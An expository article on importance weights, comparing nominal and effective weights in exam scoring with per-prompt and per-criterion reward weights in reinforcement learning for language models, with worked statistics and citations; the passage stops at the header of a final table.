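# Importance Weights on Test Items and in Reinforcement Learning Rewards

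## Weights on test items and weights in rewards

An importance weight is a number that sets how much one part of an assessment counts relative to the others. Examiners assign weights to questions when they print "10 points" beside one and "2 points" beside the next. They also weight whole exam papers. *Estimating the reliability of composite scores*, a research summary on English examinations, gives the example of an essay paper scaled to 70% of the total marks. Designers of language models have also begun to assign weights to rewards, the numerical scores from which a model learns during reinforcement learning.

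Weighting rewards is the newer practice, and it borrows openly from weighting test items. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, point out that a correct answer to a 10-point exam question is worth more than a correct answer to a 2-point question, but the usual training reward is the same for both. They therefore trained models on exam questions, giving larger rewards for questions worth more points. This raises the question of whether the rewards should have the same five-to-one ratio as the points and, if they do, whether training will shift the model's behavior toward the 10-point questions in anything like that ratio.

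Yu and colleagues did not preserve the ratio between exam points in their rewards. A correct answer earns between 1 and 2, however many points it was worth on the exam, so a five-to-one ratio in points becomes less than two to one in the reward. They worried that near-zero rewards would discourage learning on questions worth few points and that very large rewards would make training unstable. Whether behavior follows the weight is harder to settle. It depends on how a weight affects a sum of scores and how the training algorithm uses the reward.

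### Items, composites and some basic statistics

An item is one separately scored question or task on a test. A composite is a score that combines several scores by a formula, usually a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Suppose four examinees take a test with two items, an essay worth 10 points and a short question worth 2.

| Examinee | Essay (out of 10) | Short question (out of 2) | Total |
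| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Chloe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The variance of a set of scores measures their spread. It is the mean of the squared deviations from the average. The essay scores average 5, so the deviations are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The short question's variance, calculated the same way, is 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in points, like the scores. It is about 2.24 for the essay and 1 for the short question.

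Covariance measures whether two sets of scores move together. It is calculated by multiplying each examinee's deviation on one item by their deviation on the other, then averaging the products: (3 − 1 − 1 + 3) / 4 = 1. The positive sign means that people who scored above average on the essay tended to do so on the short question too. The size is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the units; marking the short question out of 20 would multiply it by ten. Correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations. Here it is 1 / (2.24 × 1), or about 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1.

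The totals have a variance of 8, which is the two item variances plus twice the covariance (5 + 1 + 2). The same formula holds for any sum of two scores.

Ben and Chloe tie because of the weights. With the same answers, Chloe would lead 7 to 6 if the short question were worth 3 points, and Ben would lead 6 to 5 if it were worth 1.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities in a loop, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in detail. The model generates one or more responses to a prompt. A scorer gives each response a reward. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better that response scored than some baseline. Then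 it adjusts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response.

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this response more likely. The size of the advantage determines how far to move them, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more likely (positive) or less likely (negative). The updated model then generates new responses and the loop repeats. Because the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole response as a single action, with one advantage for all its tokens.

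Scorers come in several kinds. The early standard was a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the mathematics in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A verifiable reward is simpler. It is 1 if the answer matches a known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A rubric reward suits tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice. A judge, usually another language model, checks the response against a list of criteria, and a formula combines the results into one number.

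The algorithms differ mainly in the baseline they subtract and in whether they rescale the result. In the formulas below, rᵢ is the reward of the i-th response, Aᵢ is its advantage, and G is the number of responses to the same prompt. The formulas leave out the penalty that most versions include for drifting too far from the starting model.

**REINFORCE** dates from 1992 and is the simplest of the family. It subtracts a baseline b, for instance the running average of all rewards so far:

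Aᵢ = rᵢ − b

A baseline that does not depend on the response itself leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

**RLOO**, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, needs at least two responses per prompt. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 responses)

As Lambert shows, this is the same as subtracting the mean of the whole group and multiplying by G / (G − 1).

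**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose developers wanted to avoid training a second large network just to estimate baselines. They sampled 64 responses per question and standardized the rewards within each group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO also clips its updates, so that no single batch of responses can move the model very far.

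**REINFORCE++** standardizes over the whole training batch, often a thousand responses or more, in place of the small group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

A variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean first and then standardizes over the batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, designed both because they distrust GRPO's group standard deviation. When all the responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, this divisor approaches zero, and GRPO inflates a trivial difference in reward until it counts as much as a large one. They write that the advantage "explodes", which is too strong, since a standardized score in a group of G can never exceed the square root of G − 1, about 7.9 for a group of 64.

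A small batch of two prompts with four responses each illustrates the differences. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One response to the hard prompt is right, and two responses to the easier prompt are right.

| Algorithm | Hard prompt: right | Hard prompt: wrong | Easier prompt: right | Easier prompt: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE (b = batch mean, 0.375) | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
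| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.29 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| REINFORCE++, group mean first | 1.60 | −0.53 | 1.07 | −1.07 |

Even without importance weights, a right answer to the hard prompt gets 1.73 times the advantage of a right answer to the easier one under GRPO, and 1.5 times under RLOO. Any weight a designer assigns is applied in addition to this existing difference between prompts.

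### Per-prompt and per-criterion weights

The word "weight" covers two different operations in this field. A per-prompt weight multiplies the whole reward for one task. In Yu and colleagues' notation the reward is

r(x, y) = s(x) × correct(y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, correct(y) is 1 or 0, and s(x) grows with the points the exam gave the question. Every response to the same prompt gets the same s(x).

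A per-criterion weight belongs to one of several scores for a single response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each criterion by importance. They turned the labels into numbers by hand: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a common error that the response should avoid. With wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

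r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* lists this method as analytic scoring, which means judging each dimension separately and then combining the results. Gunjal and colleagues also tried holistic scoring, in which the judge model sees the labeled criteria and returns one overall rating. The labels may still influence that rating, but no formula specifies by how much.

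Only per-criterion weights combine scores into a composite for each response, as a test does for each examinee. The response corresponds to the examinee and the criteria to the test items, and a group of responses to one prompt is like a small class that took the same test. It therefore makes sense to ask how widely a rubric's criterion scores vary and how they correlate.

They fit a per-prompt weight much less well. A response to one prompt has only one score, with no others to add to it. Training does aim to raise a weighted sum across prompts, the average of s(x) times the model's pass rate on x, but the model is the only examinee with such a total. The update uses rewards for individual responses and doesn't rank a class of models by their totals. In RLOO and GRPO, the baseline comes entirely from responses to the same prompt.

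Weights on the criteria in a rubric also cannot replace weights on whole prompts. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights to make rewards comparable between prompts, so a perfect response earns 1 on a prompt about a heart attack and on one about a hangnail. Doubling every weight in a rubric leaves the reward unchanged. To make the heart attack prompt count for more, a designer would have to multiply its final reward by a per-prompt weight.

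### What the designer may want

A designer who adds a weight may want to change how responses are ranked. Weights in examinations have traditionally served to rank candidates by their final marks, as AQA's *The achieved weights of examination components* notes. If the weights in force differ from the intended ones, the wrong candidates may rank highest. *The achieved weightings of assessment objectives as a source of validety evidence* (2014) warns of candidates who succeed through an unbalanced set of skills. Responses can be misranked in the same way. Suppose a rubric has one Essential, one Important and one Optional criterion, weighted at Gunjal and colleagues' values. A response that meets only the Essential criterion scores 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5, and a response that meets only the other two also scores 0.5. With equal weights, the second response would have won by two thirds to one third.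 The labels turn that win into a tie, which is not enough for a designer who thinks nothing should make up for missing an essential criterion. A per-prompt weight would not help, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number keeps their order the same.

Another designer may accept the ranking but want the model to learn important tasks sooner. The weight then acts as a local learning rate. In Yu and colleagues' derivation, s(x) multiplies the size of the gradient for a prompt without changing its direction. The algorithm can cancel this scaling, as GRPO does when it divides by the group standard deviation, which removes any factor common to the whole group. Even where the scaling remains, a model that has the capacity to master both the 10-point and the 2-point questions may reach the same final scores with or without the weight if training runs long enough. The effect would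 then appear only in the learning curves.

The most ambitious aim is to change how the model trades off conflicting tasks. The same parameters serve every prompt, so a change that helps on some questions can hurt on others. Yu and colleagues say their goal is the highest total score rather than the most correct answers, which requires such a tradeoff whenever the model cannot achieve both. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of 10-point and 2-point questions, and training could produce either of two habits. With habit A, the model correctly answers 60% of the 10-point questions and 90% of the 2-point questions; with habit B, it correctly answers 70% and 60%. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, A earns an average of 1.5 for each pair of questions, one of each kind, and B earns 1.3. With rewards of 10 and 2, A earns 7.8 and B earns 8.2. B earns more whenever the ratio between the rewards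 is above three to one. The exam's own ratio of five to one would therefore favor B, while a ratio below two to one, like the one Yu and colleagues used, would still favor A.

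## Nominal weights and effective weights in a total score

In the test that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev took, the essay was worth 10 of the 12 points, or 83%, but it accounted for only 75% of the variance of their totals. The 83% is its nominal weight, the weight a designer assigns, expressed here as a share of the points. The 75% is its effective weight, the influence it has on how the totals spread out. AQA, an English exam board, calls this the achieved weight. A designer can set the nominal weight in advance, but the effective weight also depends on how the candidates score.

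### Where the effective weight comes from

Take a total made of two components, C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are an examinee's scores and w₁ and w₂ are the nominal weights. Let d₁ and d₂ be the examinee's deviations from the average on each component, and D the deviation from the average total. Averages combine in the same way as scores, so D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The variance of the totals is the average of D², and multiplying out the square gives

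var(C) = w₁² var(x₁) + w₂² var(x₂) + 2w₁w₂ cov(x₁, x₂).

With more components there is one squared term for each component and one covariance term for each pair.

To divide this variance among the components, expand only one of the two D's in D². That gives D² = w₁d₁D + w₂d₂D, and averaging over all examinees turns it into

var(C) = w₁ cov(x₁, C) + w₂ cov(x₂, C).

Now each term belongs to a single component. Dividing by the variance of the total gives the usual formula for the effective weight of component j:

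eⱼ = wⱼ cov(xⱼ, C) / var(C).

The effective weights add up to 1 because each component gets its own variance term plus half of every covariance term it shares with another component. The essay's effective weight is (5 + 1) / 8, or 75%.

Raising a component's nominal weight by 1% raises the standard deviation of the totals by about eⱼ percent, so 1% more weight on the essay would raise it by about 0.75%.

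*The achieved weightings of assessment objectives*, written by Neil Stringer for the English exam regulator Ofqual, uses an equivalent formula. It multiplies a component's correlation with the total by the component's standard deviation, then divides by the total's standard deviation. A component therefore has a large effective weight if its marks are widely spread, if it ranks candidates much as the total does, or both.

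### Two papers weighted 70 and 30

Suppose an exam has two papers, each out of 100, with nominal weights of 70 and 30. Marks have a standard deviation of 5 on the first paper and 15 on the second, and the two sets of marks are uncorrelated.

The weighted standard deviations are 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. The weighted variances are therefore 12.25 and 20.25, which add up to 32.5. The second paper accounts for 20.25 / 32.5, or 62%, of the variance. The examiner wanted the first paper to count more than twice as much as the second, but it counts only about three fifths as much.

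If the marks instead have a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for two papers in one subject, the covariance of the weighted marks is 0.5 × 3.5 × 4.5 = 7.875. The variance of the total becomes 12.25 + 20.25 + 2 × 7.875 = 48.25, and the second paper's effective weight is (20.25 + 7.875) / 48.25, or 58%. The correlation narrows the gap between the effective weights because it adds the same 7.875 to each paper's share of the variance. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't close the gap, because the second paper's effective weight would still be 4.5 / 8, or 56%.

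Adding a constant to everyone's mark on either paper doesn't change the effective weights or the ranking. If the examiner gives everyone 20 extra marks on the first paper, the average for that paper also rises by 20, so every deviation from the average stays the same, and so do the variances and the covariance.

A paper on which everyone gets the same mark is such a constant. All its deviations are zero, so whatever its weight, it adds the same amount to every candidate's total. Stringer lists a question that comes close to this, from a biology exam that 58,613 candidates took. The question was worth two marks, and the average was 1.94. It carried 4.4% of the exam's marks but had an effective weight of 1.1%. Right-or-wrong items also have little variance when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails.

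### Effective weights in real exams

Stringer calculated effective weights for most of AQA's GCSEs and A-levels, the exams that pupils in England usually take at about 16 and 18. In one Media Studies paper, four short questions worth 12 marks each tested knowledge of concepts, and one essay worth 32 marks tested the ability to apply them. The short questions were meant to carry 60% of the weight and the essay 40%. Their effective weights were 51% and 49% among the 7,184 candidates who chose the more popular of two essay questions, and 48% and 52% among those who chose the other. On a later paper in the same course, the short questions were meant to carry 40% of the weight but carried only about 30%.

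The essay had extra influence because it was a single question, while the other marks were split among four short questions. Its standard deviation was 18% of the marks available, and each short question's was within one percentage point of that. But a candidate who does badly on one short question may do well on the next, so these deviations partly cancel when the marks are added. Judging from Stringer's figures, the four short questions together had a standard deviation of about 6 marks out of 48, or 12.5%. Splitting a block of marks into several imperfectly correlated questions therefore lowers its effective weight, even if the number of marks stays the same.

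Effective weights differ more from intended weights when marks bunch near the top of the scale. The first-year practical in A-level physical education had an intended weight of 20%, but its effective weight was less than half that. Candidates tend to choose the subject because they are good at sport, so most of them score well on the practical and their marks differ little. Stringer calls it perverse that the part of the course that attracts candidates should count for so much less than intended. In GCSE German, some candidates took the listening paper at the easier of two levels and the reading paper at the harder one. For these 1,104 candidates, listening had an intended weight of 20% and an effective weight of 8%, while writing rose from 30% to 42%.

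The errors were small on average. Across 275 GCSE units, written papers fell 0.84 percentage points short of their intended weights, and coursework, practicals and orals exceeded theirs by 0.91 points. However, positive and negative errors cancel in these averages, so individual errors may have been large in both directions.

Some of the spread in any set of marks is also luck, since a candidate would score differently on another, equally suitable set of questions. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, calculates effective weights separately for this error and for the real differences between candidates. In his hypothetical example, a test has 100 multiple-choice items worth 1 point each and four free-response items worth up to 10 points each. The designer wants a total out of 150, with 60% of the range coming from multiple choice, so he multiplies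 the multiple-choice score by 0.9, which turns 100 points into 90, and the free-response score by 1.5, which turns 40 into 60. The free-response section has the larger multiplier even though it should count for less, so nobody can judge a section's importance from its multiplier without knowing the scale of its scores.

For real differences between candidates, Brennan's effective weights are 58% for multiple choice and 42% for free response, close to the intended 60% and 40%. For error, they are 32% and 68%. Free response contributes more error because luck averages out less over only four items, and the multiplier of 1.5 magnifies what remains. Combining real differences and error gives effective weights of 56% and 44%, which look harmless but don't show that about two thirds of the error comes from the section with less weight.

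### The dispute over what influence means

The covariance term makes influence hard to define. In the two-paper exam with a correlation of 0.5, 15.75 of the 48.25 units of variance exist only because the two papers vary together. The effective weight assigns half of this amount to each paper, but other measures could divide it differently or not at all.

Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, explains the difficulty geometrically. He represents the weighted scores on each paper as an arrow whose length is their standard deviation. Two arrows are at a right angle if the papers are uncorrelated and at a smaller angle if the correlation is positive. Laid end to end, they form two sides of a triangle, and the third side represents the total. When the papers are uncorrelated, the triangle has a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem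 the square on the total equals the sum of the squares on the papers, and each paper's contribution to the total's variance is its own square. At any other angle, this equality does not hold. Carlson uses Pappus's generalization of the theorem, which puts parallelograms on the sides of any triangle, to show that a component has an unambiguous unique contribution to the variance if and only if the components are uncorrelated.

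The two-paper exam illustrates the result. The table compares four measures, each as a percentage of the variance of the total.

| Measure | Correlation 0: first paper | Correlation 0: second paper | Correlation 0.5: first paper | Correlation 0.5: second paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective weight | 37.7 | 62.3 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Squared correlation with the total | 37.7 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
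| Fall in variance if the paper is dropped | 37.7 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| Variance that the other paper cannot predict | 37.7 | 62.3 | 19.0 | 31.5 |

When the two papers are uncorrelated, the four measures agree exactly. With a correlation of 0.5, the second paper has the higher value on all four, by anywhere from 18% on the squared correlation to 65% on the variance that the other paper cannot predict. Only the effective weights still add up to 100. The squared correlations count the overlap between the papers twice and add up to almost 150. The unpredicted variance leaves the overlap out and adds up to about 50.

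The same dispute has arisen over composite indices, which rank countries or universities by a weighted average of several indicators. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that an effective weight can be negative and so cannot be a piece of the variance. Suppose two components have weighted standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.5. The variance of the total is 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, and the effective weights are −7% and 107%. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

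Sⱼ = var(average C for a given xⱼ) / var(C).

The correlation ratio is the proportion by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if everyone had the same score on component j. When the average total changes linearly with xⱼ, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation in the table. It also works when the relationship is curved, as it was for many of the indicators examined.

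The objection about negative values is weaker than it looks, because a negative effective weight tells a designer something useful: people who do well on that component tend to have lower totals. The correlation ratio has a worse defect as a measure of what weighting does, because it can be large for a component with no weight at all. If the examiner cut the first paper's nominal weight to zero, its effective weight would also be zero, but its correlation ratio would be 25%, given a correlation of 0.5 and a straight-line relationship.

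In one of Paruolo and colleagues' best-known cases, the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrollment had a weight of 1/9 and GDP per capita a weight of 1/3, yet their correlation ratios were 0.81 and 0.84. The paper concludes that in such cases the weights are "little more than cosmetic", which is a fair description of the ranking. But the index's four indicators had correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with one another, which would keep all the ratios high under almost any positive weights.

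Negative correlations between components can give equally weighted components unequal influence on the total score. Some of the Sustainable Society Index's five components were strongly negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.62. The index gave "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World" the same weight, 2/7, but holding the first constant would remove roughly two thirds of the index's variance, while holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth.

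More basically, variance may be the wrong thing to measure. *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* questions both variance and rank-order measures for exams that do not grade candidates against one another, and proposes a measure based on the value of marks. If everyone scores 90% on the first exam paper, its effective weight is zero, but under a fixed pass mark those points could be the reason that everyone passes.

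Marks can also serve as an incentive. English exams have reserved some marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar, which correlate weakly with knowledge of the subject. Stringer suggests that the purpose of these marks may be to make candidates write carefully, in which case it may not be desirable for them to reach their intended effective weight. If every candidate wrote flawlessly, the marks would have achieved this purpose, but their effective weight would be zero because everyone would score the same on them.

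### Bringing effective weights back to their targets

The simplest fix is to standardize each component before weighting it, as GRPO does with the rewards in a group. Only the division by the standard deviation matters, because subtracting the mean doesn't change the effective weights. Chang (2009), in *Choice of Weighting Scheme in Forming the Composite*, tried this on a random sample of 5,000 examinees from Taiwan's Basic Competence Test, a national exam for junior high school students. Each of the five subjects was scored from 1 to 60, with an average of about 30, and the official total weighted them equally.

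| Subject | Standard deviation | Effective weight, equal nominal weights | Nominal weight after dividing by the standard deviation | Effective weight after dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 14.4 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 20.1% |
| English | 19.5 | 25.4% | 15.2% | 19.5% |
| Mathematics | 16.3 | 21.3% | 18.2% | 19.9% |
| Natural science | 12.3 | 16.3% | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Social studies | 13.9 | 18.2% | 21.5% | 20.2% |

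Under equal nominal weights, English had more than one and a half times the influence of natural science on the total, because English marks clustered near both ends of the scale and so had the widest spread. Dividing each subject's marks by their standard deviation brought every effective weight to within half a percentage point of 20%. Small differences remained because natural science correlated most strongly with the total and English least. The rescaling hardly changed the ranking, since the old and new totals had a correlation of 0.999.

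A standard deviation reflects error and test length as well as real differences between candidates, so Gulliksen, whose 1950 textbook Chang draws on, warned against routinely dividing by it. He preferred to divide by the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, which gives more weight to reliable tests. In the Taiwanese data, this left English at 25%, while another scheme, based on reliability alone, raised it to 40%. Neither scheme was designed to equalize influence, and a test designer may have to choose between the most dependable total and equal effective weights.

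Standardizing works less well when the intended weights are unequal. In the two-paper exam, it gives both papers a standard deviation of 1, and weights of 70 and 30 change these to 0.7 and 0.3. If the papers are uncorrelated, the effective weights are proportional to the squares, 0.49 and 0.09, which makes them 84% and 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are 75% and 25%, and only with a perfect correlation would they be 70% and 30%. At any lower correlation, the first paper, which counted for too little before standardizing, now counts for too much.

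Standardizing does not remove the effect of correlations either. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates faculty on publications, teaching and administration, all standardized and equally weighted. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could complain that teaching counts almost three times as much. By effective weight, teaching (39%) still counts more than publications (23%), but only 1.7 times as much.

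A designer can instead solve for the nominal weights that produce the intended effective ones. In the uncorrelated two-paper exam, a 70 to 30 split of the variance requires the first paper's weighted standard deviation to be √(70/30), or about 1.53, times the second's. Because the second paper's marks are three times as spread out, the first paper's nominal weight must be 3 × 1.53, or about 4.6, times the second's, which gives weights of 82 and 18. With a correlation of 0.5, the weights would be 85 and 15.

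For more components the equations need a computer, but they always have a solution if every target is positive and no component is an exact weighted sum of the others. With tⱼ for the target of component j, the required weights minimize

var(C) / 2 − (t₁ log w₁ + t₂ log w₂ + … + tₖ log wₖ).

This function is bowl-shaped and has exactly one minimum over positive weights. At that minimum, wⱼ cov(xⱼ, C) = tⱼ for every component, so the effective weights are in the intended proportions.

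There is no such guarantee for squared correlations. Paruolo and colleagues looked for nominal weights that would put these in the intended ratios for five indices, and for four of them the only solution included negative weights. A country or university would lose points for doing better on an indicator with a negative weight. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where "Sustainable World" needed a weight of 0.41 and "Sustainable Use of Resources" only 0.16 to become equally important. Whether a designer can achieve the intended influence may therefore depend on how they define influence.

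Both repairs use a group's standard deviations and correlations, which the examiner learns only after the exam. By then the candidates have used the printed marks to decide what to study and how long to spend on each question. Stringer warns that re-weighting afterwards undermines those plans, and that the new ranking may differ from the one the candidates would have produced had they known the new weights. Teachers may also adjust to the change, creating a new imbalance the following year. He suggests changing the questions instead. The Media Studies papers could test knowledge of concepts with some longer questions, or application with some shorter ones, provided that each question still measures the intended skill.

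## Why unequal weights often change total scores very little

Chang's rescaling of the five subjects in Taiwan's Basic Competence Test changed their effective weights, yet the old and new totals correlated at 0.999. Such results are common. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other traits, have known since the 1930s that two quite different sets of weights can put people in nearly the same order. Some concluded that unequal weights are hardly worth the effort. Whether they are right about a particular test depends on how many components it has, how the components correlate and how much the weights differ.

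### A formula for the effect of weighting

Suppose a test has n items, each with variance 1, and that every pair of items has correlation r. Let U be the unweighted total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, and let W be the weighted total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Let w̄ be the average weight and c the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. If half the items have weight 1 and half have weight 3, the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and c is 0.5.

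Each weight is the average weight plus a deviation from it, so the weighted total splits into two parts:

W = w̄U + D, where D = (w₁ − w̄)x₁ + (w₂ − w̄)x₂ + … + (wₙ − w̄)xₙ.

D is everything that unequal weighting contributes. Every item has the same covariance with U, and the deviations of the weights add up to zero, so the covariance of D with U is zero. The variances of the two parts are

var(w̄U) = n w̄² [(1 − r) + nr]

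var(D) = n w̄² c² (1 − r).

Since the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of W. The squared correlation between W and U is the share of that variance that comes from w̄U:

ρ² = [(1 − r) + nr] / [(1 + c²)(1 − r) + nr].

The term nr comes from the variation the items share, and it grows with every item added. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio approaches 1 on a long test, where nr is much larger than the c² term. D contains only the variation specific to each item, and a candidate who does unexpectedly well on one heavily weighted item will probably do unexpectedly badly on another. When r is zero, the items share no variation, and ρ² is 1 / (1 + c²) however long the test is.

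The table gives the correlation ρ for several cases. A c of 1 occurs, for example, when one item in five has six times the weight of the others.

| Number of items | c = 0.5, r = 0 | c = 0.5, r = 0.2 | c = 0.5, r = 0.5 | c = 1, r = 0 | c = 1, r = 0.2 | c = 1, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
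| 20 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With 50 items, even a modest correlation of 0.2 between items is enough that weighting some items three times as heavily as others barely changes the ranking.

The formula also accounts for the Taiwanese result. The official total in effect weighted each subject's standardized score by that subject's standard deviation, and the five standard deviations have a c of only 0.16. If every pair of subjects correlated at 0.7, which is plausible for school subjects, the formula gives a correlation of 0.999 between the official total and the new one.

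Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, derives a more general version for items whose variances and correlations differ:

ρ² ≈ 1 / [1 + c²(1 − α)].

Here α is coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank people. When all items have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r, α equals nr / [(1 − r) + nr], and the approximation becomes the exact formula above.

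In that simple case, alpha is also the correlation between the unweighted totals on two tests made up of different items of the same kind. For 50 items with r = 0.2, alpha is 0.93. Replacing all 50 questions with equally suitable ones would therefore change the ranking more than tripling the weight of half of them, which leaves a correlation of 0.99. For five items, the correlation is 0.56 after replacing the questions and 0.95 after tripling the weights. Weights matter more on a short test than on a long one, but on a short test the choice of questions matters far more than the weights.

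### Wilks's result and Wainer's theorem

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved the general result in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). As Wainer (1976) summarizes it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, once there are enough positively correlated variables, "virtually any combination of them will yield the same prediction". Wilks's result covers weights that stay spread over many items. If all the weight goes to a single item, c² is n − 1, and the correlation with the unweighted total falls toward the square root of r as the test gets longer, which is only 0.45 when r = 0.2.

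Wilks considered totals with no outside outcome to predict, which is the usual situation for an examiner. Wainer studied weights used to predict something, such as a student's later grades. The standard way to choose these weights is regression, which finds the ones that minimize the average squared error of the predictions. Wainer asked how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by giving every predictor the same weight instead, which is called unit weighting.

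Wainer's equal-weights theorem applies to k uncorrelated predictors and an outcome, all standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It assumes that the true regression coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. He concludes that if the forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the outcome's variance.

The proof starts with one predictor x and an outcome y. Let β be the true coefficient and a the coefficient that the forecaster uses instead. The prediction error is

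y − ax = (y − βx) + (β − a)x.

Regression leaves y − βx uncorrelated with x, so the variances of the two parts add up:

var(y − ax) = var(y − βx) + (β − a)².

A wrong coefficient therefore reduces the explained variance by only the square of the error, which is small when the error is small. If the true coefficient is 0.9, using any value from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by at most 1% of the outcome's variance. With k uncorrelated predictors, replacing every coefficient with 0.5 gives a total loss of (β₁ − 0.5)² + … + (βₖ − 0.5)², and the expected loss is k times the average of one of these squares.

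Wainer miscalculated that average. He integrated the squared error from −0.25 to 0.25, which gives 1/96, but did not divide by the interval's width, 0.5. Dividing gives 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48, twice the printed bound. He made the same mistake in his one-predictor example, where the expected loss should be 0.0033 instead of 0.00067. Rozeboom credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978.

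Rozeboom also found that the theorem applies to hardly any real problem. Uncorrelated predictors explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared coefficients, and that sum cannot exceed 1. Under Wainer's assumptions, the average squared coefficient is 0.5² + 1/48, or about 0.27. Three predictors would explain 81% of the variance and four would explain 108%, so the theorem holds for three predictors at most.

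The expected loss is still k/48 when the predictors are correlated, provided the coefficients vary independently, although Wainer thought it would obviously shrink. Correlation adds a term 2r(β₁ − 0.5)(β₂ − 0.5) for each pair of predictors, but these terms average to zero when the coefficients are independent.

A weaker claim still holds. Each predictor explains 13/48 of the variance on average, and unit weighting loses 1/48 of the variance per predictor, or about 8% of what regression could have explained. The general formula gives the same result, since the coefficients have a c² of 1/12 and, with r = 0, the squared correlation is 12/13. But the loss is this small only because the coefficients lie well away from zero. Wainer writes that the result is the same for any interval of width 0.5, which is true of the absolute loss. If the coefficients range from 0 to 0.5, however, each predictor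 explains only 4/48 of the variance on average, and unit weighting loses a quarter of that.

Wainer's second argument is stronger because it does not depend on the theorem. Researchers don't know the true coefficients, so they have to estimate them from a sample. Regression fits chance patterns in that sample along with the real one, which makes it less accurate on new cases. A few extreme cases can also change the estimates a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated, so they can predict new cases better than regression weights even when the true coefficients are unequal.

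### Unit weights against regression weights

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who compared statistical predictions with those of human experts. An early report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), describes how he had an assistant build prediction formulas with random weights. The assistant gave each variable's weight the correct sign, drew its size from a bell-shaped distribution, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set. On average, the random formulas predicted better than the experts in most of the data sets and no worse in the rest. Formulas with equal weights predicted better than the random ones.

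Dawes gives the fullest set of figures in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), using studies he and Corrigan summarized in 1974. The table lists correlations between predictions and actual outcomes. "Regression, new cases" means the researchers estimated the weights on one group and tested them on another.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
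| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
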